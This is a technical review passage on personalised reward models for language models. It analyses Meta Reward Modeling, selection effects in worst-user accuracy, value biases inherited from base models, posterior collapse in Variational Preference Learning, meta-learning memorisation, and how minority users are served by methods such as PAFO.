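Meta Reward Modeling, the system from Cai and colleagues, applies MAML to very few weights. It starts from a finished reward model, Skywork-Reward, which is itself a fine-tuned version of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Skywork-Reward turns each response into 4,096 numbers, and these stay fixed. Two base reward functions, φ₁ and φ₂, convert the numbers into two scores, and a user's reward is a weighted sum:

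r(response) = w₁ × φ₁(response) + w₂ × φ₂(response)

The inner loop takes a single step and changes only w₁ and w₂. The outer loop changes the base functions that all users share and the starting values of both weights. In training, 10% of a user's pairs form the support set and the other 90% form the query set.

Plain MAML minimises the average error, so it can do well by serving the majority. To counter this, Cai and colleagues give more weight to users with large errors after adaptation. If L is a user's query error and c a threshold, the user's error counts with weight

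σ((L − c) / γ)

where γ controls how sharply the weight rises and σ is the logistic function. In the main experiments γ is 0.5, the threshold separates the harder half of a batch from the easier half, and each batch contains two users. If their errors are 0.9 and 0.5 and the threshold lies midway, the weights are 0.60 and 0.40, so the harder user counts one and a half times as much.

A large error can come from unusual tastes, careless answers or an unlucky handful of pairs, and this objective treats them all alike. That may be why emphasising the hardest users more strongly did not help. Cai and colleagues, using batches of eight, set the threshold to favour the hardest half, fifth or tenth of users. Favouring the hardest tenth gave the lowest accuracy, both overall and for the worst-served tenth and fifth of users.

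### What one inner step can change

The published equations describe ordinary gradient descent, in which step size depends on the slope of the error. However, according to the paper's implementation notes, both loops use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step. The usage example in Cai and colleagues' released code also creates a new Adam optimiser for each user, with a learning rate of 0.001.

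Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. At the first step, both averages contain only one gradient, g, so after Adam's standard corrections the change in a weight is

−0.001 × g / √(g²) = ±0.001

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each weight moves up or down by 0.001, whatever the user said and however often. With two weights there are only four possible results, so a single step can sort new users into at most four types.

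Suppose φ₁ rewards thoroughness and φ₂ rewards brevity, with starting weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A detailed answer scores one point higher than a concise one on thoroughness and one point lower on brevity, so the model starts with a reward gap of 0.6 and predicts a 64.6% chance that Ruth will choose detail. After one step, the weights are 0.799 and 0.201, and the predicted chance is 64.5%. It would take about 300 such steps to make the two weights equal.

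Training can compensate to some extent, because the outer loop also sets the scale of the base functions. If their scores differ by hundreds of points between responses and the starting weights are small, a weight change of 0.001 could reverse a prediction. The published results do not include the size of the learned weights. On the model card, *Meta Reward Modeling (MRM)*, the evaluation command for PRISM uses one inner step at a learning rate of 0.001, while the usage example uses five steps.

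Gradient descent moves the model further for a user whose answers contradict the starting point more strongly. Adam's first step, whatever its scale, moves the model as far for Ruth as for someone with mildly unusual tastes, so it covers the smallest fraction of the distance for the users who have the furthest to go.

### Results on PRISM and Reddit TLDR

Cai and colleagues tested the system on two datasets, PRISM and Reddit TLDR. PRISM contains conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models from 2023. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), participants opened each conversation with their own prompt and rated up to four responses to it on a hidden scale of 1 to 100. Cai and colleagues kept the 1,287 people with at least six conversations. Reddit TLDR contains comparisons between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. After filtering, it has only 40 people, but about 3,750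 pairs for each person.

In both datasets, Cai and colleagues trained on half of the users and treated the other half as new users. The system adapted to each new user on half of that person's data and predicted their choices in the other half. For Reddit TLDR, they limited the feedback to 50 pairs per new user and 100 or 150 per training user. They repeated the whole procedure with 20 random splits.

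| Accuracy on new users | PRISM | Reddit TLDR, 100 pairs | Reddit TLDR, 150 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward V1 without further training | 59.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| One shared model trained on this dataset | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Meta Reward Modeling on V1 | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Meta Reward Modeling on V2 | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

The headline comparison for PRISM is 65.2% against 64.2%, but part of that gain comes from a newer version of Skywork-Reward that most of the competing methods did not use. With the older version, the gain is 0.7 points. Training one shared model on PRISM added 4.7 points to Skywork-Reward's own score, so most of the improvement came from learning what PRISM's participants like in general.

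A gain of 0.7 points is also small compared with the differences between laboratories. Bose and colleagues used the same dataset and a very similar split, but reported 61.0% for their shared model, 3.2 points below the figure from Cai and colleagues. The gain on Reddit TLDR is larger, at 1.2 to 1.3 points on the older version, which is consistent with the richer feedback there.

Cai and colleagues also removed one component at a time, again on the older version of Skywork-Reward.

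| Version | All new PRISM users | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 64.9% | 37.9% |
| Without extra weight for hard users | 64.5% | 37.2% |
| One network instead of weighted base functions | 63.8% | 37.2% |
| Separate fit for each user, no meta-learning | 63.1% | 36.1% |

Fitting each user's weights separately was worse than not personalising at all. The version closest to ordinary MAML, which adapts a whole network in both loops, was also worse than not personalising. Using two base functions instead of one helped slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference.

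When new users gave more examples, accuracy rose for every method. Meta Reward Modeling stayed ahead throughout. Cai and colleagues note that its lead was clearest with very little feedback, and they credit a starting point that captures what users have in common. A good starting point would produce that lead even if the inner step did almost nothing. The published ablations do not score new users from the starting weights without adaptation, so some or all of the 0.7 points could come from a better shared model instead of from personalisation.

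### The worst tenth of users

The system predicted only 37.9% of choices correctly for the tenth of new PRISM users it predicted worst, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Cai and colleagues observe that the competing methods also fall below chance, and attribute this to diverse or atypical preferences. If they are right, these users are like Ruth, and the reward prior systematically mispredicts their preferences.

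However, the same test pairs determine both who is in the worst tenth and what that group scores. Some people land in the group through bad luck, just as some fair coins come up heads only three times in ten flips. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for every user, the binomial distribution would give the scores that selection alone would produce.

| | Worst 10% | Worst 20% | Worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
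| 4 test pairs per user | 21% | 32% | 46% |
| 10 test pairs per user | 37% | 44% | 53% |
| 20 test pairs per user | 46% | 50% | 57% |
| Reported by Cai and colleagues | 37.9% | 43.9% | 53.2% |

With ten test pairs per user, chance alone reproduces all three reported figures to within about half a point, so the result would not be evidence that some users are harder to predict than others.

Cai and colleagues report an average of six conversations per user, which leaves about three for testing, but they don't report the number of test pairs. That number depends on how one turns ratings into pairs. Bose and colleagues had an average of 3.9 examples for adapting to each new user, about one per conversation, which would suggest roughly four for testing. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) counts every possible pair in each turn. Four responses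 make six pairs, so the opening turns of three conversations could supply 18, and later turns would add more.

The reported score makes four pairs very unlikely. With four, selection alone would have pushed the worst tenth down to 21%, and real differences between users would have pushed it lower. The average number of pairs must therefore be around ten or higher. But pairs that share a response are not independent, so 18 pairs from three prompts provide less information than 18 separate comparisons.

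If users had 20 independent test pairs, chance would explain a drop to 46%, and real differences would explain the rest of the drop to 37.9%. Even then, bad luck would account for part of the low score of many people in the worst tenth. A rough calculation that shrinks their scores toward the mean, as with Clemente's batting average, puts their accuracy on new pairs at about 50%. For them, the model would do no better than guessing, but it would not predict the opposite of what they want.

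Selection lowers the worst-tenth score for every version of the system, so it distorts comparisons between versions less. Giving hard users extra weight raised accuracy by 0.4 points across all new users, 0.7 for the worst tenth and 0.4 for the worst fifth. The worst-tenth scores have standard deviations of 0.8 to 0.9 points across splits, so the method may simply have helped everyone a little.

Reddit TLDR is much less prone to selection effects, since each user has nearly 1,900 test pairs and chance moves a score by only about one point. But the worst tenth of its 20 new users is two people. On PRISM, one could avoid selection effects by using half of each person's test pairs to identify the worst tenth and the other half to score it.

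### Values inherited from the base language model

Developers usually build a reward model by fine-tuning a language model, so what the language model learned from its training text is a starting point that comes before the one MAML learns. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on two families of language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. One of the ten was the Llama-based version of Skywork-Reward that Cai and colleagues used for their V1 results.

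Each reward model scored single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A standard psychological word list identified which words express agency, meaning individual goals such as freedom and success, and which express communion, meaning relationships such as love and family. Across 27 positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Across 27 prompts about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

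The same contrast appeared in the language models themselves, before any reward training. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities p and q that two language models give to each word. The difference log q − log p acts as an implicit reward that would turn the first model into the second. Because this difference alone gives extreme values to junk words that neither model would produce, they multiplied it by the average of p and q. To check the resulting measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and it recovered all ten. In all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

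To separate the effect of the language model from that of the feedback, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same preference pairs and the same procedure for both. One dataset had about 77,000 pairs, and from a second they drew sets of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000. With the 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two reward models narrowed at first, then stopped changing about a third of the way through training. With the second dataset, larger sets narrowed the gap further, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of it.

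The runs with more data also took more gradient steps. Each model went through its pairs twice in batches of 16, so the largest set took about eight times as many steps as the smallest. In the linear model, more steps alone would reduce the influence of the starting point. But the run with 77,000 pairs stopped converging with most of its steps left, so more steps on the same pairs are not enough. One possible reason is that ordinary preference data rarely includes choices between freedom and love. Training would then barely change that part of the model, as happened with Ruth's taste in tone.

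In two cases the gap remained even with about 100,000 pairs or more. A reward model built on Qwen, Alibaba's language model, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did, and the gap between it and the Llama-based model did not close at the largest data size. With the 77,000 pairs, that gap seemed to widen during training. The other case was two existing reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, that a different team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training included a penalty that preserves the language model's ability to write, and Christian and colleagues suggest that it may also have preserved the inherited values.

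The measurements show how the models differ from each other, not which of them is closer to what people value, and they come from one-word answers. No one tested whether the difference persists in Meta Reward Modeling, whose base functions are trained on PRISM on top of Skywork-Reward. If it does, a new user has little power to correct it. Ruth's feedback can change only the weight given to each of the two base functions, not the functions themselves or the 4,096 numbers they take as input.

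## When does a reward model ignore the user's feedback altogether?

Fine-tuning by gradient descent moves a model at least slightly toward the user's answers, because the update rule is fixed. A method that feeds the answers into a network may not, because the network must learn during training how to use them and sometimes learns to ignore them. The data weight is then zero, so Ruth's estimate on the rating scale would be 2, the population mean, whether she had given four ratings or 134.

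### Variational Preference Learning

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), from Poddar and colleagues, has an encoder that turns a user's labelled pairs into a user vector z and a decoder that uses z to score new responses. In the version for language models, a pre-trained language model converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers. The encoder combines the numbers for the preferred and rejected responses in each pair, then merges the results from all the user's pairs. For each coordinate of z, it outputs the mean μ and standard deviation s of a bell curve, and the model draws the coordinate at random from that curve.

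Training adjusts both networks to maximise the average over users of

log P(user's label | z) − β × KL

The first term is higher when the decoder predicts the user's labels well. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the user's curves are from the prior, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one coordinate,

KL = ½ (μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

The KL is 0 when μ = 0 and s = 1, and it grows as the curve moves away from 0 or becomes narrower. If Ruth's pairs led to μ = −1 and s = 0.5, the KL would be 0.82. The developer chooses β, the weight on the KL.

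The KL term discourages the encoder from giving each training user a precise private code that would mean nothing for a new user. But it also penalises any response to feedback. If the KL is 0 for every user, the encoder returns the same curves whatever a user says, and z is random noise. The decoder learns to ignore z, which leaves one reward model for all users. This failure is called posterior collapse, where "posterior" means a distribution updated on evidence.

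### When ignoring the user costs least

In the earlier population, 99% of users want answers of type A, 1% want type B, and each label matches the user's real preference 80% of the time. Without any information about the user, the best prediction is A with a probability of 79.4%. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, and it averages 0.509. A decoder given every user's type would reduce this only to 0.500, because the decoder without user information already predicts most labels correctly.

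Personalisation therefore reduces the loss by about 0.008 per label. To tell the two types apart, the encoder must give them different curves, which requires an average KL of at least 0.056, by an information-theoretic bound. If each draw of z predicts one label, the reduction in loss outweighs the KL penalty only when β is below about 0.15. At β = 1, the standard value in the underlying theory, the reduction can never outweigh the penalty in this setting, because the vector cannot carry more information about a label than about the feedback it came from.

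The saving is tiny only because it is averaged over all users. For a B user, the penalty per label is 1.31 with the user-blind decoder and 0.50 with a decoder that knows the type. B users make up 1% of the population, so this difference of 0.81 adds only 0.008 to the training loss.

### Collapse with four types of user

*Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) was the first paper to report posterior collapse in preference learning. Kim and Kim simulated users with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses for several qualities. Each user cared about only one quality. In one version, users valued either helpfulness or honesty, and a second version added users who valued instruction-following or truthfulness. The encoder saw up to eight pairs of responses per user.

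Kim and Kim tried three KL weights, from 0.0000003 to 0.00003, with two sizes of the Llama 3 language model and three random seeds per setting. With four types, VPL collapsed at every weight. The ranges below cover the averages at the three weights.

| Method | Two types, 3B model | Two types, 8B model | Four types, 3B model | Four types, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 62.3% | 62.6% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
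| VPL | 62.0–62.4% | 62.5–62.7% | 56.9–57.0% | 57.1–57.3% |
| Swap-guided method | 62.6–63.3% | 63.4–63.7% | 61.5–61.6% | 61.9–62.5% |

The KL penalty cannot explain these collapses. Even at the largest weight, a KL of 100 would add a penalty of only 0.003 per label, and the swap-guided method's lead of about five points suggests that a useful vector was worth more than that. With two types, VPL collapsed completely at the smallest weight but not at the two larger ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the penalty caused the collapses.

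A better explanation is that training gets stuck. Kim and Kim suggest that text preferences are ambiguous and hard to compress, so the encoder's early output is unstable and the decoder learns to rely on the responses alone. Changing z then hardly alters any prediction, so the encoder gets almost all its training signal from the KL term. In their plots, the encoder's means and variances carry some information at first and then drift to the prior's values. The optimiser, a variant of Adam, may make this worse because it rescales each step, so even a very small KL weight can move the encoder quickly once nothing opposes it.

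VPL did much better in its original tests. Using the older language model GPT-2, Poddar and colleagues reported 61.5% accuracy with four user types, compared with 53.5% for a single shared model, and 74.8% compared with 49.8% with two types. But they had removed every pair on which all the users agreed, so a decoder that ignored the user could do little better than guess. They had also set the KL weight to 0 for these datasets. Kim and Kim's version with two types must contain many pairs on which users agree, since a single reward model for everyone scores 62% on it. Real feedback is probably closer to that version, because most people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one.

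The swap-guided method creates a fictional opposite for each user by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in every pair. An extra training term pushes the two users' means in opposite directions and keeps their variances similar. The method also uses the swapped pairs to help reshape the bell curves into more flexible distributions, and it lets z rescale the decoder's inputs instead of only adding to them.

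The extra training term matters less than the method's name suggests. On the 8B model, accuracy was 62.1% without it and 62.2% with it, though on the 3B model, removing it lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%. The method's lead over the shared model also depends on the amount of feedback. When Kim and Kim gave the 3B model only two to four pairs per user, the swap-guided method scored 58.1% and the shared model 56.9%. The test users belonged to the same four types as the training users, so the results do not cover someone like Ruth, whose type may be nearly absent from training.

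### Three tests for collapse

Equal accuracy with and without personalisation does not prove that a model has collapsed, because the feedback may contain nothing to learn. When Poddar and colleagues reversed a random half of each user's labels at test time, VPL's accuracy fell to that of the shared model, as it should, since the labels no longer contained any information about the user. On a dataset with only one type of user, VPL scored 77.2% and the shared model 77.0%. Kim and Kim therefore use three procedures to examine the model's internals.

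You can test for a collapsed model by running a user's pairs through the encoder, swapping the preferred and rejected response in every pair, running them again, and comparing the means and variances from the two runs. In a collapsed model, the output does not change. On a simple dataset about pets, where the two types of user disagree only about cats and dogs, the 3B model's means changed sign when the labels were swapped. The 8B model's output stayed the same, and its accuracy was 75%, compared with nearly 100% for the 3B model.

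This test examines only the encoder, so it misses a decoder that ignores an informative vector. It also uses an unrealistic user. Someone who reverses every label prefers wrong answers to right ones, and an encoder could detect that but still miss the differences between real people, such as Ruth, who differs from the average user only in how much detail she wants.

One test is to count the active dimensions of z. A dimension is active if the variance of the encoder's mean across test users exceeds a small threshold, which Kim and Kim set at 0.005. In the collapsed runs, none of the 1,024 dimensions was active.

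A high count of active coordinates can be as misleading as equal accuracy. With two types of user, the 8B version of VPL had about 91% of its coordinates active at the two larger KL weights, yet it was no more accurate than the shared model. The encoder reads the text of the pairs as well as the labels, so its output can vary with the topics a user saw. In another experiment, Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the labels and removed the part of their method that lets z rescale the decoder's inputs. About 80% of the coordinates stayed active, but accuracy fell from 61.4% to 58.1%.

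A low count is also hard to interpret, because the number of coordinates a model needs depends on how many ways users differ. One is enough to separate two types of user. Ballou, Alameda-Pineda and Reinke (2022), in *Variational Meta Reinforcement Learning for Social Robotics*, trained simulated robots to adapt to new reward functions, such as how strongly to avoid people on the way to a target. In one task with three reward components, the encoder used only one of its three latent dimensions, and the robot learned less well than one that received the true weights. They recommend checking the KL of each dimension, which is near zero if the dimension has collapsed. After a partial collapse, a model might adapt to Ruth's taste in length but ignore her taste in tone.

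A third test **replaces the encoder's vector with a random one**. The model predicts a user's choices with the encoder's z and again with a z drawn from the prior, and the test compares the probabilities given to what the user actually chose. In the collapsed runs, the difference was negligible. Unlike the other two tests, this one includes the decoder.

However, a large difference does not prove that z describes the user. The decoder may predict poorly from a random draw simply because it had little training on similar vectors. Using another user's inferred vector would be a stricter comparison. The difference is also an average, so it could be large even if the vector helps the common types of user and does nothing for a rare one.

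A model can pass all three tests and still override the user. Ruth's four ratings gave an estimate of 1.4 with a data weight of 0.2. If she reversed them all, the estimate would rise to 1.8. Her feedback changes the estimate, but the model predicts that she likes detail either way.

The term "posterior collapse" sometimes refers to a different fault. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports it for VPL in two simulated control tasks, but the encoder's means there became "not a number", the value a computer returns when a calculation breaks down. This numerical failure is easy to spot.

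### Solving the training tasks without the examples

A meta-learned reward model can also learn to ignore feedback when something else in the training data identifies each user. Suppose one training user asks only about cooking and likes detail, while another asks only about gardening and likes concision. The prompt identifies the user, so the model can learn to favour detail for cooking and concision for gardening. It will then predict every training label without using any feedback. When Ruth asks a cooking question, it will favour the detailed answer regardless of her feedback. The PRISM dataset might allow this shortcut, because participants wrote their own opening prompts.

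In *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019), Yin, Tucker and colleagues named this the memorisation problem. Memorisation is complete when the model makes the same prediction for a new input whatever examples it receives. It differs from ordinary overfitting because the model may do well on new inputs from its training tasks and fail only on new tasks. Their example is a system that recommends prescriptions. If it can recognise its training patients from their symptoms, it may never learn to use a patient's medical history, in which case it will not adapt to new patients.

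Yin and colleagues demonstrated the problem with handwritten characters. In each task, a model saw one drawing of each of 20 characters, labeled with a number, and then had to label new drawings. Researchers normally shuffle the numbers between tasks, which forces the model to use the examples. When each character instead kept the same number in every task, MAML memorized the numbers for the training characters. On new characters it scored 7.8%, barely above the 5% expected from guessing.

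In another experiment, the model had to work out how far an object in a picture had turned from its standard position. A network needs examples to learn a new object's standard position, but it can memorise all the training objects when there are only 50. The models that memorised had lower training error than those that learned to adapt, so a developer who chose by training error would have chosen the wrong model.

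Memorisation stops an encoder-based model from learning to use the user's examples, so it cannot benefit from them later. MAML still takes gradient steps for a new user, but from initial weights that were not trained for adaptation.

Yin and colleagues propose a remedy that limits how much information the shared weights can hold. It gives each weight that does not adapt to the user a normal distribution and adds a KL penalty for departing from the standard normal. Storing every training task in those weights then incurs a large penalty, so the model has to get the information from the examples. With this penalty, MAML's score on new characters rose from 7.8% to 83.3%. VPL's KL term has the opposite effect, because it penalises information that comes from the user.

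They also found that measuring accuracy on the training tasks before any adaptation is a simple way to detect memorisation. High accuracy at that point, with poor results on new tasks, indicates that the model did not need the examples. For a reward model, the same check would measure how accurately it predicts training users' preferences without their feedback. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) places every meta-learner on a spectrum according to how much it relies on the new task's data and how much on what earlier tasks had in common. Complete memorisation is the end of the spectrum where the new task's data has no weight.

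Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, apply the idea of shuffled labels to personalised chatbots. Each simulated user writes in a particular style, such as enthusiastic or dry, and a hidden random table determines which taste in answers goes with that style. Enthusiastic users might want persuasive answers in one run and the opposite in another. The methods learn the table from training users' feedback, then have to infer a new user's taste from their earlier messages. Because the table is random, stereotypes about enthusiastic people don't help, and Spohn and colleagues prove that a system that ignores the user wins exactly half its comparisons on average.

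The test was designed this way because ordinary evaluations can count good writing as personalisation. When a language model was told to act as if it knew the user well, but was given no information about the user, an AI judge raised its personalisation score from 0.81 to 1.78 on a ten-point scale.

The most reliable method in the test used a classifier to predict the user's strongest preference and wrote it into the chatbot's instructions. With the stronger of two language models, it served 1.79 users better than the unpersonalised version for each user it served worse. A method closer to VPL compressed the user's messages into a vector and fed it to the language model. It did not improve significantly on the unpersonalised version.

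### New users as blends of old ones

Methods that take the user's examples as input can still fail to learn anything new from them. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on simple mathematical tasks. Each task used a hidden list of eight numbers to turn inputs into outputs, and the model had to infer how from up to 16 noisy examples. The researchers varied the number of different tasks in training while keeping the total number of training sequences the same.

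With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved as if no other tasks existed. Its predictions matched a weighted average of the old tasks, in which the weight of task i is proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors of task i on the examples) / 2σ²)

with σ² as the noise variance. A new task therefore came out as a blend of the old tasks that fitted its examples best.

Suppose a model of this kind had seen only three training users, whose values on the rating scale were 1, 2 and 3. Ruth's four ratings average −1, and their noise has a standard deviation of 2. The formula gives the three training users weights of 92%, 8% and 0.2%, so Ruth's estimate is 1.08. That is closer to the truth than the 1.4 from the bell-curve prior, but more ratings would only move it toward 1, the value of the training user most like her. It would never turn negative, as the bell-curve estimate did at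 the 33rd rating.

The transformers began to solve new tasks once they were trained on enough different tasks, with the threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, their predictions were close to those of ridge regression, which is Bayesian inference with a bell-curve prior over all possible tasks, including ones absent from training. This prior still pulls the estimate for a new task toward the average, but enough examples can overcome that pull.

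Below the threshold, more sequences from the same tasks tied the model more closely to those tasks, while above it they improved performance on new ones. If personalised reward models behave similarly, collecting more labels from a narrow group of people could make a model worse at inferring what anyone else wants. The threshold rose with the number of hidden values in each task and with the size of the network, so its level in this experiment does not indicate how many users a reward model needs.

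### Examples that contradict a language model's expectations

FSPO and similar methods put the user's preference pairs into a language model's prompt, so what the model learned in pretraining also acts as a prior. Several recent experiments tested how readily contradictory examples in the prompt override what language models learned in pretraining.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, examples with consistently reversed labels, such as "negative" for every positive film review. Without examples, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model labelled 90% of the reviews in one dataset correctly and 92% in another. After eight reversed examples, about 52% of its answers followed the reversed labels. The effect was still growing at eight examples, the most tested. One reversed example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage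 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. Krishna Kumar nonetheless concludes that models of this size cannot learn the reversal from a few examples.

Other results suggest that a strong prior gives way slowly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a language model needed substantially more examples to adopt reversed sentiment labels than to adopt a persona. A mathematical model of belief updating predicted the language model's behaviour with a correlation of 0.96 on data not used for fitting. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), models that process images became more accurate as they saw more examples, including when the picture contradicted what they had learned to expect. The larger models were still improving between 16 and 32 examples.

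In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly measured the weight of the prior in five large models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They built 25 prediction tasks from physics formulas. At first the two inputs had the same value in every example, so only their names showed which role each played in the formula. The models followed the names, and swapping the names reversed the predicted relation. Ma and colleagues then replaced some of the examples with ones that contradicted the names. The predictions shifted toward the examples as the number of contradictions grew, and in four of the five models the shift was consistent with Bayesian updating.

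These tasks and the reversed film reviews contradict a language model's very firm expectations about physics and the meanings of words. The model probably has weaker expectations about how much detail a particular person wants. If so, five of Ruth's choices would influence it more than five reversed reviews would.

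## Which users are misread, and how badly?

In tests on simulated users, some personalised reward models predict minority users' choices less accurately than chance, while others trained on the same data do almost as well for the minority as for the majority. Studies with real people rarely report more than an average across users.

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown. It compares seven ways of training a reward model on two simulated populations, each with a minority made up of 15% of users.

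### Two simulated populations

Personal-LLM is a dataset in which ten existing reward models score eight chatbot answers to each prompt. Zhao and colleagues created 100 simulated users by giving each one random weights for the ten models' scores. Each user prefers the answer with the highest weighted score and rejects the one with the lowest.

They then calculated each user's support rate, which is how often the other users would make the same choices:

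support rate = agreements / (N × (U − 1))

Here N is the number of the user's preference pairs, U is the number of users, and an agreement is another user ranking one of those pairs the same way. If Ruth had 20 pairs and there were 99 other users, they could agree with her up to 1,980 times. If they agreed 396 times, her support rate would be 20%. The 15 users with the lowest rates became the minority.

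Each user's random weights came from a distribution that puts almost all the weight on a single reward model. The 100 users therefore fall into about ten types of roughly ten users each, and the minority probably consists of one or two of these types. A minority type has about as many users as any other type, but it disagrees more with the rest of the population.

The DSP (domain-specific preferences) dataset has five answers to each prompt, each in a different style. Of the 500 simulated users, 60% prefer academic answers, 25% business answers, and 5% each entertaining, literary and ordinary answers. The last three groups are the minority. Each pair contains an answer in the user's favourite style and a random one of the other four. A user's support rate here is the share of users with the same favourite, so it isn't comparable with the rates in Personal-LLM.

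| Method | Personal-LLM minority | Personal-LLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| Learned user embeddings | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Embeddings with a fairness penalty | 71.3% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 79.0% |
| Embeddings with reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
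| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

VPL and GPO both infer a user's taste from examples, yet they did about as badly as a model with no personalisation for minority users in DSP, and worse than that model for minority users in Personal-LLM. On Personal-LLM, GPO scored almost 23 points lower than the model with no personalisation for the minority and one point higher for the majority.

### Why 31% is worse than not knowing

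A model that is merely unsure about a user would be right about half the time. To score far below 50%, it must systematically predict the option the user rejects. On the original reward-gap scale, Ruth picks the detailed answer 27% of the time, so a model that always predicts detail for her would be 27% accurate. Reversing its predictions would raise its accuracy to 73%.

Because of how DSP is designed, a model that favors the majority's preferred styles produces such scores. In half of a minority user's pairs, the rejected answer is academic or business-like, so a model that always ranks those two styles first gets all of these pairs wrong. The other half compare two minority styles, where the model can only guess, so its overall accuracy is 25%.

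A model that ignored the user and put the more popular of two styles first 84% of the time would score 79% on the majority and 33% on the minority. These scores are very close to the results for the shared model, VPL and GPO, so all three could have got their results while making almost no use of what they knew about the user. For VPL, posterior collapse would be one explanation.

The groups here depend on users' preferences rather than the model's mistakes, so the selection effect behind Meta Reward Modeling's low worst-user scores does not arise.

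### Methods that served the minority better

A user embedding is a list of numbers that the model stores for one user ID and learns from that user's training pairs. With embeddings, accuracy on the DSP minority rose to 70%, more than double VPL's, possibly because each embedding is learned directly from its own user's labels. VPL and GPO must first learn a general rule for reading examples, and the majority supplies most of the data for that rule.

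Even this model could be confidently wrong about a minority user. Zhao and colleagues describe a user who likes literary answers and preferred job-hunting advice written in verse. The model's reward gap was −3.77, which means it assigned the user's choice a probability of only 2%, compared with 66% for PAFO.

Reweighting multiplies the training error on minority users' pairs by a number slightly above 1. Zhao and colleagues tried 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. Even 1.3 raises the minority's share of the total weight only from 15% to about 19%. On DSP, reweighting raised accuracy for the minority by 3.1 points and lowered it for the majority by 2.0. Because the majority is much larger, overall accuracy fell from 77.1% to 75.8%, so a developer who looked only at the average would have rejected the change. Among the weights that reduced inequality, the researchers reported the one that was best for the majority,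 so a different weight might have helped the minority more.

PAFO, the researchers' own method, tries to help the minority without hurting anyone else. It has three stages:

1. Train a model with user embeddings on everybody. This model mostly reflects the majority and later serves as its teacher.
2. Copy the model and continue training the copy on minority users alone, which produces a specialist teacher for them.
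3. Start a third model, the student, from the specialist's weights and train it on everybody's pairs, with each pair's target coming from the teacher for that user's group.

The last stage is distillation. Each target is the Bradley-Terry probability that the teacher assigns to the user's actual choice. If the minority specialist scores Ruth's choice 1.5 higher than the alternative in one of her pairs, the target is 82%. A student with a gap of −0.5 assigns her choice only 38%, so training raises it toward 82%. The training objective also keeps the ordinary Bradley-Terry error. Group labels determine which teacher to use during training, but the finished model doesn't need them.

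The student has to learn from both teachers because the minority specialist alone loses too much accuracy on majority users. It reached 86.7% accuracy on minority users in Personal-LLM and 82.7% in DSP, but majority accuracy fell by 15 and 29 points, to 74.5% and 49.4%. PAFO avoided that loss and kept about a third of the specialist's gain for the minority. PAFO's lead over simple reweighting is small. On Personal-LLM, it correctly predicted only five more of the 300 test pairs from the 15 minority users.

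### Known users and new users

Each Personal-LLM user supplied 20 pairs for training and another 20 for testing. The DSP users must also have supplied training data, at least for the methods with embeddings, because a model has no learned embedding for an ID that was absent from training. Barreto and colleagues call prediction for known users "intra-user generalisation" and prediction for new ones "inter-user generalisation". They point out that VPL's original tests also covered only known users.

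These failures are more likely than the successes to carry over to new users. VPL and GPO process a new user's examples with the same networks as a known user's. If those networks misread a minority taste that was present in training, they are very unlikely to get it right for a newcomer. The 70% from learned embeddings, by contrast, depends on a long-term record for each user. A newcomer would need an embedding fitted to a few answers, which Zhao and colleagues did not test.

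Other simulations do include new users. *CoPL* (2025) accurately inferred an unseen user's preferences from eight labelled pairs, but these users belonged to the same preference groups as the training users. Barreto and colleagues defined users by whether they liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. Their model predicted about 70% of choices correctly for 500 new users after ten examples from each.

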